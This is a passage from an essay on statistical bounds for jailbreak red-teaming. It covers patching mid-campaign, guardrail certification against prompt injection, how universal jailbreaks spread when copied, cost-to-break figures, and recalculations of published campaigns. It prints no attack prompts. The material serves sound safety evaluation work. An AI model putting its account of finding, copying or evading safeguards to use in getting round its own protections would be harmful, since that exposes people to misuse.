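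If readers know that there were twenty campaigns, they can divide the 5% error by twenty, which raises the clean campaign's upper bound to 0.60%. Pooling the results of all twenty would be better. At this rate, the campaigns would produce about 60 successes in 20,000 attempts, and the pooled upper bound would be 0.37%. Readers can't make either calculation if the developer doesn't disclose the other nineteen campaigns, and nothing in the clean campaign's data would reveal them. Organisers can prevent this by registering each campaign publicly before it starts.

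### Patching during a campaign

Suppose testers find three jailbreaks in the first 600 attempts, the developer fixes them, and the remaining 400 attempts all fail. Only the last 400 attempts tested the current system, and they give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or 0.75%. It would be false to report no successes in 1,000 attempts, and wrong to report the 0.30% bound calculated from that count.

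If the organisers are sure that the patch can only have reduced the rate, they may count all 1,000 attempts with their three successes. The upper bound is then 0.77%, so the assumption doesn't lower it here. Rerunning the first 600 attempts on the patched system also adds little evidence. The developer wrote the patch to stop the three that succeeded, so they would be expected to fail, and the other 597 had already failed before the patch.

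The bound of 0.75% also depends on the organisers having planned only one round of patching. If they patch and retest until a round is clean, meaning that all 400 attempts fail, each round gives them another chance of a lucky result. If the true rate is 0.75% and the patches never help, each round has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean round in ten is 40%. The organisers can correct for this by allowing an error probability of 2.5% in the first round and halving it in each later round. A clean first round then gives a bound of 0.92%, and a clean third round gives 1.26%.

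The three earlier successes should still affect a Bayesian's prior for the patched system. Kaur points out that a reproduced success is strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output, while failures are almost no evidence that it cannot. A new filter leaves that ability in place. Putting prior weight on a jailbreak rate of zero therefore requires a reason to think that the patch closed every route, including those nobody has found.

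An estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, can be used to estimate the chance that an attempt hits a jailbreak nobody has found yet. It divides the number of jailbreaks found exactly once by the number of attempts. The estimate is 3/600, or 0.5%, if the three successes used three different jailbreaks, and zero if they all used the same one. Three successes are too few for a precise estimate, but in the first case the estimate equals the observed success rate before patching, so a patch that blocks only those three jailbreaks may have achieved very little.

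Suppose a reader thinks a narrow patch that leaves the rate at 0.5% and a general one that reduces it to 0.05% are equally likely. After 400 clean attempts, the probability of a narrow patch falls from 50% to 14%. If the reader believed the false claim of 1,000 clean attempts, that probability would fall to 1%.

### Many categories at once

If the organisers spread the 1,000 attempts evenly over 20 categories of misuse, each category gets 50. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the jailbreak rate in any one category is 5.8%. The 0.30% bound applies only to the average rate across all 20, which can be low even when one category is weak. If one category had a rate of 5.8% and the others zero, the average would be 0.29%.

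The 5.8% bound is valid for a category that the reader chose in advance. For all 20 bounds to hold at once, the organisers can allow each a 0.25% chance of error, which raises the bound to 11.3%. Alternatively, they can commit beforehand to basing every category's bound on the total number of successes in the campaign. If there are none, a bound of 5.8% holds for all 20 categories at once, but a single success in any category raises all 20 bounds to 9.1%.

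The same correction lets people choose among many decision rules after seeing the data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested rules for when to trust an image classifier and when to pass the image to a person. The 315 combinations of scoring method, threshold and sample size were all fixed before Gogulapati looked at any of the labels used for certification. With a 5% error probability divided among them, certifying that a rule's error rate was below 5% required at least 171 accepted images, even with no mistakes. With 250 images available, two of the five scoring methods could not certify any rule at that level. For 1,000 jailbreak attempts with no successes, a correction for 315 comparisons would raise the upper bound from 0.30% to 0.87%.

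### Tuning and certifying on different attacks

Dividing the error among candidates works when the developer fixes the list before testing, but not when the developer uses the test attacks to write a new candidate. In the extreme case, a filter could store the 1,000 test attacks and block only those. With only one candidate to correct for, the calculated bound would still be 0.30%, even though the filter would stop no other attacks.

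*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* avoids this by using 20% of the examples to write instructions for a guardrail (a judge that blocks attacks), a separate 60% to certify them, and the remaining 20% only for a final check. The paper's simpler method wrote 20 sets of instructions from the first part and certified them on the second, dividing a total error of 10% among them.

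Certification was hard when data were scarce. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification. To be certified as having a miss rate below 10%, a set of instructions could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. None of the 20 candidates met this limit with either of the two language models used as judges.

Their second method uses the certification results to improve the instructions, but reveals very little about those results. It first calculates a bound from the training attacks and rejects the candidate if that bound is too high. Otherwise it checks the bound against the certification attacks, and usually reports only that the bound was cautious enough. If the check fails, it releases a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search ends when the allowance runs out. This method found certifiable instructions in all twelve prompt-injection settings, compared with eight for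 the simpler method. In another experiment, with 50 random splits of one dataset at each of two target miss rates, all 99 certified guardrails met their target on the final test attacks.

A red-team campaign can use the same separation by using the results of the first 600 attempts to patch the safeguards and reserving the last 400 for certification. Those last 400 attacks also have to stay secret, since a developer who has seen them can tune the next version to stop them. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold such test sets and control access to them.

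Even with a properly separated test, the certified result applies only to the kind of attack tested. In the guardrail study, the certified rate is the chance that a single attack gets through. The researchers also took 30 attacks and tried up to 100 altered versions of each. At least one version got through for 80% of the attacks with instructions from one ordinary optimiser, compared with at most 7%, or two attacks out of 30, with instructions certified for a 10% miss rate. This is encouraging, but the 95% upper bound for two out of 30 is about 20%. The researchers prepared the altered versions in advance and used the same ones against every guardrail, so they didn't test an attacker who learns from each refusal.

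## From the tested rate to the rate in use

The invented campaign's bound of 0.30% applies to attempts from the same source as the testers'. After release, other people attack the model with other methods and aims, and the campaign alone sets no limit on how often they succeed. Kaur shows this with an extreme case. Suppose one method always works, all others always fail, and testers use the working one in one attempt in a million. Nearly every campaign of 1,000 attempts would find no jailbreaks. If almost all attempts after release use that method, almost all will succeed.

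### Linking the two sources

To carry a bound from the test to real use, a developer has to assume something about how the two sources are related. The simplest assumption is that no kind of attempt is more than w times as common in use as in the test. Each kind contributes its share of attempts times its success rate to the overall rate. If no share grows by more than a factor of w, the total can't either:

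rate in use ≤ w × rate in the test.

With w = 10, the bound for the invented campaign rises from 0.30% to 3.0%. A single method could account for the whole increase. If it worked 30% of the time and nothing else ever worked, an increase in its share of attempts from 1% in testing to 10% in use would raise the jailbreak rate from 0.30% to 3.0%.

The formula holds only if each kind of attempt succeeds as often in use as in the test, so the definition of a kind has to include the attacker's skill and the model's settings. It fails for kinds that the test left out, since no finite w covers them. If these make up 1% of attempts in use, the developer has to allow for all of them succeeding, and the bound becomes 4.0%.

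Choosing how finely to divide attempts into kinds is difficult. In the July 2026 test by Timm and colleagues, the random attacks came from more than 100 million combinations of components, and the red-teamer picked 500. If every combination is its own kind, each of those 500 was at least 200,000 times as common in the hand-made pool as in the random one, and multiplying a bound of 0.30% by 200,000 gives a useless bound far above 100%. If each of the 23 basic strategies is a kind, w is close to 1, because both pools used the strategies about equally often. But a w close to 1 would have been badly wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the share of universal jailbreaks was 26 times as high in the hand-made pool because of what the red-teamer combined with each strategy.

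Success rates can also differ greatly between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 models, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.19% for single-turn attacks and 11.16% for multi-turn ones. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%, a ninefold increase. All three Amazon Nova models had lower rates for multi-turn attacks, so a factor measured on one model may not apply to another. Settings mattered too, with Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate about 45 percentage points lower when its reasoning mode was on.

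Organisers who have some idea of what attackers will do can design the test to keep w small. If they expect a method to make up 10% of attempts in use, they can give it 10% of the test.

### Benchmark prompts and real queries

Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

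Using both benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. On the distance measures Kaur calculated, they were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

This comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because the queries come from ordinary use. Most ordinary use has nothing to do with jailbreaks, so a good set of attack prompts ought to look different from it. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similarity scores don't provide a value for w either, because a change in wording can affect a filter much more or much less than the size of the change suggests.

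Developers could estimate w from their own logs. But I expect those logs to be least complete for successful attacks, because an attack that evades the safeguards may also evade the monitoring that would label it as an attack.

### Repeated tries

Even if the rate in use equals the tested rate, attackers can raise their chance of success by trying more than once. At a rate of 0.30% per try, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 95% chance of at least one success.

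If 1% of methods work 30% of the time and the rest never work, the average rate is still 0.30%. But an attacker who picks a method at random and uses it for all 1,000 tries has only a 1% chance of at least one success, because only 1% of methods ever work.

Both cases fit one formula. Let P be the chance that a single try is safe, meaning that it fails to jailbreak the model, and let P vary from method to method. For a given method, K tries are all safe with probability P^K. Averaging over methods, which we write as E, gives the chance of at least one success:

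1 − E[P^K].

The table compares three ways success rates could vary across methods, each with an average of 0.30%. In the middle column, the rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 132.9.

| Tries with one method | All methods equal | Beta-distributed rates | 1% of methods work 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.97% |
| 100 | 26% | 20% | 1.0% |
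| 1,000 | 95% | 58% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% | 1.0% |

For a given average rate, differences between methods can only lower the chance of success for an attacker who keeps using one method. They don't protect against an attacker who switches methods. In all three cases, someone who tries 1,000 randomly chosen methods once each has a 95% chance of success.

The expected number of successes is also the same in all three cases, at three per 1,000 tries. If all methods are equal, those successes are spread over 95% of attackers. In the last column, 1% of attackers get about 300 each and the others get none.

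*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from reliability engineering, where testers stress a component to make it fail sooner. The method samples responses to the same prompts many times at several temperatures, treats each response as an independent trial, and projects the failure rate onto sustained use. A failure is any response that the judge doesn't label safe and coherent, so the rate includes incoherent responses as well as unsafe ones. Broadwater acknowledges that correlated responses would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. If responses are correlated but the mix of prompts stays the same, the projected average number of failures is still valid, but the projected chance that a particular user sees at least one failure is not.

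### Forecasting success over many tries

Two research groups published work in 2026 on how quickly success grows with the number of tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the formula 1 − E[P^K] and ask what happens when K is large. By then nearly all the remaining failures come from the safest prompts, so only the top end of the distribution of P matters. They write the highest possible value of P as e^(−μ), and use a second number, ν, to describe how rare prompts near that value are. The chance that all K tries are safe is then approximately proportional to

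e^(−μK) × K^(−ν).

If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the chance of seeing no unsafe response falls slowly, as a power of K. If even the safest prompts have some chance of an unsafe response, μ is positive and the chance of seeing none eventually falls exponentially. In the first column of the table, μ is 0.003 and ν is zero. In the last column, both are zero because most methods never work, and the chance of success levels off at 1%.

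Halder and colleagues, who published a summary through Harvard's Kempner Institute, tested open Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench and other benchmarks, with another language model as judge. Without an attack, success grew slowly. Adding adversarial text to the prompts could make it grow exponentially, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, success grew slowly even under attack.

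The paper also offers an explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model in which possible responses form clusters, some of them unsafe. A weak attack makes the unsafe clusters slightly more likely but leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, while a strong attack gives every prompt some chance of producing an unsafe response. The model fits the two kinds of curve, but the summary gives no forecast error, so we can't tell from it how well a curve fitted to a few tries would predict the results of many.

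Feng and colleagues did measure forecast error. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, tried each one 100 times, and predicted the share that would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Their method fits a Beta distribution to the counts of successes and uses its first parameter, a, in the formula

forecast for N tries = 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^a,

where S is the share of requests that have already succeeded within n tries. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%.

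Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no success in 100 tries as impossible to jailbreak. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 tries and a 99% chance of showing at least one in 1,000.

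The improvement is real, but Feng and colleagues tested it on models that were easy to break. In every combination, at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 tries. They also extrapolated only tenfold in this comparison, whereas a popular model may face millions of attempts. Their results also show that comparing attacks by a single try can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

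Neither approach gives a useful forecast from a campaign with no successes. In the method of Feng and colleagues, the best fit is then *a* = 0, which means that every request is perfectly safe, so the forecast is zero for any number of tries. The formula of Halder and colleagues has two unknowns, μ and ν, and there is no curve from which to estimate them.

We can still get an upper bound without knowing how the methods differ. Suppose each of the 50 testers draws one method at random and uses it for all 20 attempts. The tester-level bound of 5.8% then means that E[P^20] is at least 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%. For an attacker who makes more than 20 tries with one method, E[P^K] can't be lower than E[P^20] raised to the power of K/20. The 95% upper bound on the chance of success within K tries is therefore

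1 − 0.05^(K/1000), for K of 20 or more.

This gives 5.8% for 20 tries, 26% for 100 and 95% for 1,000, the same as if all attempts were independent. The bound is higher for attackers who switch methods. The clean campaign does not rule out that 5.8% of methods work every time, and if they do, someone who tried 100 different methods once each would have a 99.8% chance of success.

### When attackers share a method

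Attackers copy each other's methods, so the success rate can rise even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a day and 0.30% succeed, which is 30 successes a day. Someone then posts a method online that works 30% of the time. If a tenth of the attempts use it, there are about 327 successes a day and the rate is 3.3%. If half of them use it, the rate is 15%. An upper bound computed before the method was posted may have been correct for the old mix of attempts, but it is now far too low.

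A fixed w helps little here. If the posted method's share of attempts rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten, w is at least 1,000, and the invented campaign's bound becomes useless. The developer has to limit the damage by patching quickly. Gleave, writing with Rich Barton-Cooper, says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. In the example where a tenth of attempts copy the method, about 980 attempts would succeed in the three days before a patch, instead of 90.

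Patching a published prompt may leave the underlying technique usable. Timm and colleagues mostly wrote their own versions of the techniques behind public prompts, because developers patch widely circulated prompts and they expected exact copies to work less well. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some successful jailbreaks used components that a person could find in about fifteen minutes on public forums and code repositories.

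Universal jailbreaks make sharing more dangerous because one copied method works on most requests in its field. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 prohibited questions. If every attempt has an independent 0.30% chance of success, the attacker needs about 6,700 attempts on average. Suppose instead that 0.4% of methods are universal and work 75% of the time, while the rest never work. The average rate is still 0.30%, but the attacker needs about 333 attempts to find a universal method and get the first answer, and only about 25 more for the other 19. Anyone who copies the method needs about 27 attempts for all 20 answers.

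The average rate is therefore a poor summary of the risk from universal jailbreaks. It is the same in both cases, even though one attacker needs almost 19 times as many attempts as the other, and someone who copies a working jailbreak needs hardly any.

### Methods nobody has tried

The organisers could use the Good–Turing estimate after a patch to estimate the rate of undiscovered jailbreaks, but after a clean campaign it gives zero because there are no jailbreaks to count. They can still apply it to all the methods that testers tried. If 120 methods appear exactly once in a log of 1,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt uses a method absent from the log is 120/1,000, or 12%.

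To see why this works, suppose a method makes up a share q of all attempts. The chance that it appears exactly once in n attempts is n × q × (1 − q)^(n − 1). Dividing by n gives q × (1 − q)^(n − 1), which is nearly the chance that the method is missing from the log and then appears on the next attempt. Adding over all methods gives the estimate.

The 0.30% bound already covers these new methods for further attempts from the same source, because it applies to everything the source might produce. The 12% matters mainly for real use. If one in eight attempts by the organisers' own testers would use a new method, the log is far from a full list of what attackers might do, and anyone who claims that w is small needs a good argument.

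The estimate depends on how finely the organisers classify methods, since a coarse classification leaves few that appear only once. Testers who share ideas reduce the number of such methods, which makes the log look more complete even though they have explored less. The estimate also can't show whether an untried method would work or be universal.

### Reporting the cost of a break

Some testers report how much money or time it takes to find a jailbreak. These measures account for repeated tries, which a rate per attempt leaves out. Gray Swan, for example, reports a 6.2% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt on its benchmark for biological misuse. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 96% of the time. If 6.2% of attacks always worked and the others never did, repeating one attack 50 times would still succeed 6.2% of the time.

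To get the dollar costs on FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests in five fields and tested each attack in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the field and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%. Testing in stages saved money because most attacks failed in the first stage.

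The results depend heavily on the definition of cost. For Grok 4.5 and cybersecurity, dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks gives $24 each. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one would spend. They included the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and counted attacks built from mostly the same components as partial duplicates. The estimate is $206 if the attacker first screens attacks cheaply and $954 if the attacker runs the full test on each. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, so it is more trustworthy than any single price.

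The leaderboard gives only a minimum of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the team found no universal jailbreaks. It gives the same minimum for biological misuse on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This figure reflects how much testing the team did, so it can't show which of these models is safer. The July results predate Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, but FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out.

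Timm and colleagues' formula calculates the average cost over many attackers, so their 95% confidence in this minimum applies only to that average. If the rate of universal jailbreaks is at its upper bound of 0.30%, an attacker has to test about 333 attacks on average, but 63% of attackers will find one sooner. About 5% will find one within the first 17 attacks, at a cost of roughly $730. A report should therefore give a low percentile of the cost as well as the average, since developers also worry about attackers who get lucky.

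The judge's mistakes make the minimum even less certain. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would therefore score about 69% on average. If the misses were independent, it would pass the final stage only about one time in six. An attack would have to work on 98% of requests to score 75% on average. The team acknowledges that it may have missed jailbreaks, but argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

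That argument is weakest for the models with no universal jailbreaks. All the real successes in the check came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained none, so it can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses successes on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Estimates of the time needed to find a jailbreak require similar care. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took the UK AI Security Institute's team five hours, against ten minutes for other harmful content. Suppose the seven hours that the team needed for some models came from one search, and that the chance of success is the same in every hour. The 90% confidence interval for the true average search time would then run from 2.3 to 136 hours. If five independent teams took seven hours on average, the 95% lower bound on the true average would be 3.8 hours. Attackers who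 learn during the search break the assumption of a constant chance, so even these wide limits understate the uncertainty.

A cost to break also covers only the search for a jailbreak. If someone spends $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, the search cost is $14.20 per user.

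## Writing the report and checking someone else's

The same 1,000 failed attempts in the invented campaign have so far given 95% upper bounds of 0%, 0.19%, 0.30%, 0.55% and 5.8%. A published bound therefore means little unless the organisers explain what kind of statement it is and what they assumed. They should choose the kind based on how the reader will use it.

### Choosing a statement

A regulator who applies one rule to many models should ask for the Neyman bound, because it limits how often the reported bound falls below the true jailbreak rate. An auditor can check it in a spreadsheet, and nobody has to argue about priors.

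The regulator still has to decide whether a few errors are acceptable. With 40 models and a 95% bound for each, on average at most two bounds will be too low. But if the campaigns are independent, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 87%. If all 40 bounds have to hold together with 95% confidence, each gets an error probability of 0.125%, and 1,000 attempts with no jailbreak give a bound of 0.67% instead of 0.30%.

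The Neyman bound is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model. The developer needs a probability statement about that model's jailbreak rate, which a posterior provides.

But after a clean campaign, that probability depends heavily on the prior, so outsiders have little reason to trust it unless someone independent agreed to the prior before testing. I still want developers to publish any posterior they relied on, along with the prior and the costs, so readers can see where they disagree.

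A fiducial or confidence curve suits readers who want a bound at every confidence level without a prior. After 1,000 attempts with no successful jailbreak, the whole curve is given by one formula, 1 − α^(1/1000). Readers may mistake the curve for a posterior, though, and it adds no information to the counts, since anyone who has them can draw it. A sensible default is to publish the counts and the Neyman bound every time, and to add a posterior when somebody used one to make a decision.

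### Wording for the invented campaign

Suppose the organisers sampled testers and tasks at random from lists, as in the design described earlier. They tested model 3.1 with filter set 7. The Neyman statement could read:

> We drew 50 testers at random from our list of qualified people and gave each of them 20 random tasks. Each task was one conversation of up to ten messages with model 3.1 and filter set 7. We fixed the total of 1,000 conversations before testing, and none succeeded. If the conversations were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of such conversations is 0.30%. Our method gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of campaigns. If we assume only that the testers were independent of each other, the bound on the chance that a tester succeeds at least once in 20 conversations is 5.8%.

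For the Bayesian statement, suppose testers had 5 successes in 1,000 conversations with the previous version, and the organisers count each old conversation as a tenth of a new one:

> We estimated the chance that a conversation with model 3.1 and filter set 7 succeeds when the tester and task are drawn at random from our lists. Our prior combined a uniform distribution with the results for model 3.0 (5 successes in 1,000 conversations) at one tenth of their weight. Under this prior, the success rate had a 10% probability of being at most 0.30%. We then ran 1,000 conversations, a number we fixed in advance, and none succeeded. That probability is now 91%, and the 95% upper credible bound is 0.35%. We treated the conversations as independent.

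The stopping rule doesn't affect this posterior, but readers need it if they want to compute a Neyman bound from the same counts.

The statement for the curve could read:

> For any confidence level 1 − α chosen before the campaign, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − α^(1/1000), which is 0.07% at 50% confidence, 0.23% at 90% and 0.46% at 99%. The rate is for single conversations with model 3.1 and filter set 7, with testers and tasks drawn at random from our lists. We fixed the number of conversations at 1,000 in advance and assumed that they were independent. We used no prior, and the bound is the highest rate that the count does not rule out at the chosen confidence level.

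A fiducial statistician would add that the rate has a 5% probability of exceeding 0.30%.

Press releases and summaries tend to shorten such statements, and the short versions are often wrong.

| Sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "We are 95% sure that the rate is below 0.30%" (from a Neyman bound) | The 95% describes the method. A probability for this model requires a prior, and with the prior above it is 91%. |
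| "The model has a 0% jailbreak rate" | This is the observed share of successes. If the true rate were 0.1%, 37% of campaigns would observe the same. |
| "The jailbreak rate is 0.30%" | The bound is the highest rate that the test could not reject. It is not an estimate of the rate. |
| "At most 0.30% of attackers can jailbreak the model" | The 0.30% is per conversation. The bound per tester is 5.8%. |
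| "Another 1,000 attempts would fail too, with 95% probability" | If the rate is 0.30%, that probability is 5%. With a uniform prior it is 50%. |
| "The new version has a lower bound, so it is safer" | A larger campaign can lower the bound even if the safeguards are no better. |

Timm and colleagues attach "95% confident" to their minimum cost, which is a borderline case. Statisticians will read the phrase as describing the method, but most other readers will probably read it as a probability.

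### Recalculating a published campaign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that needs little compute screens every conversation using the model's internal activations and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak. To turn this result into a rate, a reader needs to know the number of trials and what counted as a success.

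Testers received eight prohibited questions, along with sample questions and their grading rubrics, and could win up to $35,000. A language model graded each answer, which passed if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all eight questions. The team also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that passed on more than five. In about 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

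Anthropic's summary gives 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, without an interval. Under the binomial model, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds for several units. The paper's results section and its appendix on red-teaming don't give the number of testers, so the last two rows use invented numbers.

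| Unit | Trials | Universal jailbreak (none found) | High-risk vulnerability (one found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 198,000 | 0.0015% | 0.0024% |
| Eight queries, one per question | 24,750 | 0.012% | 0.019% |
| Tester, if there were 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Tester, if there were 20 | 20 | 14% | 22% |

A single query is a poor unit because a universal jailbreak has to work on eight questions. Even the second row assumes that testers spent every query on complete tests of new attacks. They averaged 114 queries per recorded hour, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests that many queries came from scripts or were small variations of earlier ones. The bounds per tester are thousands of times the bound per query, but they allow for testers who repeat themselves and learn as they go. If the chance of success was the same in every hour, the recorded hours also give a 95% lower bound of about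 580 hours on the average time to a universal jailbreak.

Several assumptions behind these bounds are hard to check. The results section and appendix don't specify how the testers divided the queries among themselves, what ended the campaign, whether the filters changed during it, or how often the grader missed a real success. The query count also depends partly on the results, because the team counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. It did this to exclude people who used the free access for other purposes.

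An older abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference's website gives different figures, with more than 560,000 queries and 0.036% of production traffic refused. These figures belong to an intermediate design that used two external classifiers and did not read the model's activations. The final paper lists this design separately, with the same refusal rate. A reader who applied the older query count to the final system would get a bound of 0.0005% per query on universal jailbreaks, about a third of the correct figure.

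The final paper gives 0.00878 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the intermediate design and 0.00505 for the final one, and describes the final system as the most robust of the four it covers. At just over 560,000 queries, the first rate implies five findings, so the comparison is between five findings in about 569,000 queries and one in 198,000. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the final one would have had at most one of the six findings about 52% of the time. The final system's upper bound of 0.0024% is higher than the intermediate design's 0.0018% because testers sent it fewer queries.

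Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. If 299 prompts produce no harmful responses, the same tester can put an upper bound of 1% on one model's harm rate.

A Bayesian would also consider the previous generation of filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming for universal jailbreaks. But according to Anthropic's later summary, participants in a bug bounty on that generation found one universal jailbreak. This is a good reason to put little prior weight on a rate of zero for the successor.

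All these bounds apply to people working for a bounty, and other attackers may do better. In October 2026, Anthropic reported comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations and took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. These were later bounties, so the comparison doesn't contradict the earlier count, but it shows how little a bound for human testers can reveal about an attacker with such a system.

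### What developers disclose

Cunningham and colleagues disclose more than most. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from the GPT-4 technical report of 2023 to the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, and found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and denominator. Kaur doesn't name it in that passage, but the four flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card fit the description. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it includes nothing from the past year and a half, so practice may have improved since.

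Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic's report sums up biological risk as low but not negligible, and that there doesn't seem to be a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". Such a rating combines the strength of the safeguards with how many people would attempt an attack and how far they would get, so nobody can work back from it to a jailbreak rate.

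Anthropic can reasonably defend not relying on a rate per attempt, because people can copy a universal jailbreak, so its availability matters more than the average success rate. The company's February report has a section on whether highly effective universal jailbreaks are available and how they get fixed. But a claim about availability still depends on a finite search, and readers need to know how large the search was.

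The August report puts numbers on parts of its threat model. For novel biological weapons, thezvi cites a 1% to 10% chance that a given group makes a serious attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group and decade. Both ends depend on judgement, but the range shows readers how uncertain the estimate is, which the word "low" does not.

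The report also changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". Without numbers attached to the words, readers can't tell how large a correction this was.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers another disclosure in the August report, that the filters did not run on some contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people produced that traffic, according to thezvi, and an "internal use" flag had switched the filters off. A bound from testing the filters does not apply to conversations that bypass them. If one attempt in 200 reached the model unfiltered and all of those succeeded, the overall jailbreak rate would be at least 0.5%, however well the filters did in testing. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the system end to end.

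Public trackers don't always give intervals either. The front page of Gray Swan's tracker lists break rates to a tenth of a percent without any. For the 2.8% in its November contest, the 95% margin would be about 0.01 percentage points if all 5.7 million messages were independent. It would be about 0.3 points using the ρ of 0.39 estimated earlier from the number of testers without a break, assuming all testers put in equal effort. That could matter when two models are a few tenths of a point apart. FAR.AI's leaderboard does use a 95% bound for models without a recorded universal jailbreak.

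### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-row template that a developer would fill in for each model and category of harm before using a clean result in a safety argument. The first rows cover the threat model, how testers tried to elicit harm, and what counts as one trial. The next rows record the exact number of trials and successes, the number of responses per prompt, the Clopper–Pearson bound, and a separate bound from a model of clustering.

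Other rows concern the strength of the evidence. The developer gives the loss ratio and prior odds behind the release threshold, and the rates at which the same procedure breaks an unsafe model and an acceptable one. Kaur also wants to know how far the prompts differ from real use and how well the safeguards withstand kinds of attack left out of earlier tests.

One row is for the claim that the result supports. Kaur ranks the possible claims by the number of trials they need, from a plain upper bound, which needs the fewest, to a hundredfold shift in the odds, which needs the most. The invented campaign can support a hundredfold shift when the comparison is between rates of 1% and 0.5%, which takes 915 clean attempts. For 0.1% against 0.05%, even a twofold shift takes 1,386, so the organisers may claim only the upper bound of 0.30%. In the last row, developers state whether the harm may be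 too rare for any feasible test and, if so, name the other evidence they rely on.

Kaur argues that developers already have the data for every row, which seems right for the counts but not for the two break rates. Kaur concedes that the rate for an acceptable model is the harder of the two to estimate. An upper bound on that rate is enough, since using one understates the evidence from a clean result. The template also requires a value of ρ "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but ρ can't be estimated from a run without successes.

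I would add four rows: the version of every filter, the stopping rule, the number of other campaigns on the same model, and the share of known successes that the judge catches. Testing the procedure on an unsafe model partly checks the judge, because a judge that misses successes would lower the measured break rate there too. Kaur separately recommends registering the sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, and the stopping rule could naturally be registered with them.

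### Questions for a reader of a clean result

The questions below come in order of how far the answer could raise the invented campaign's bound of 0.30%.

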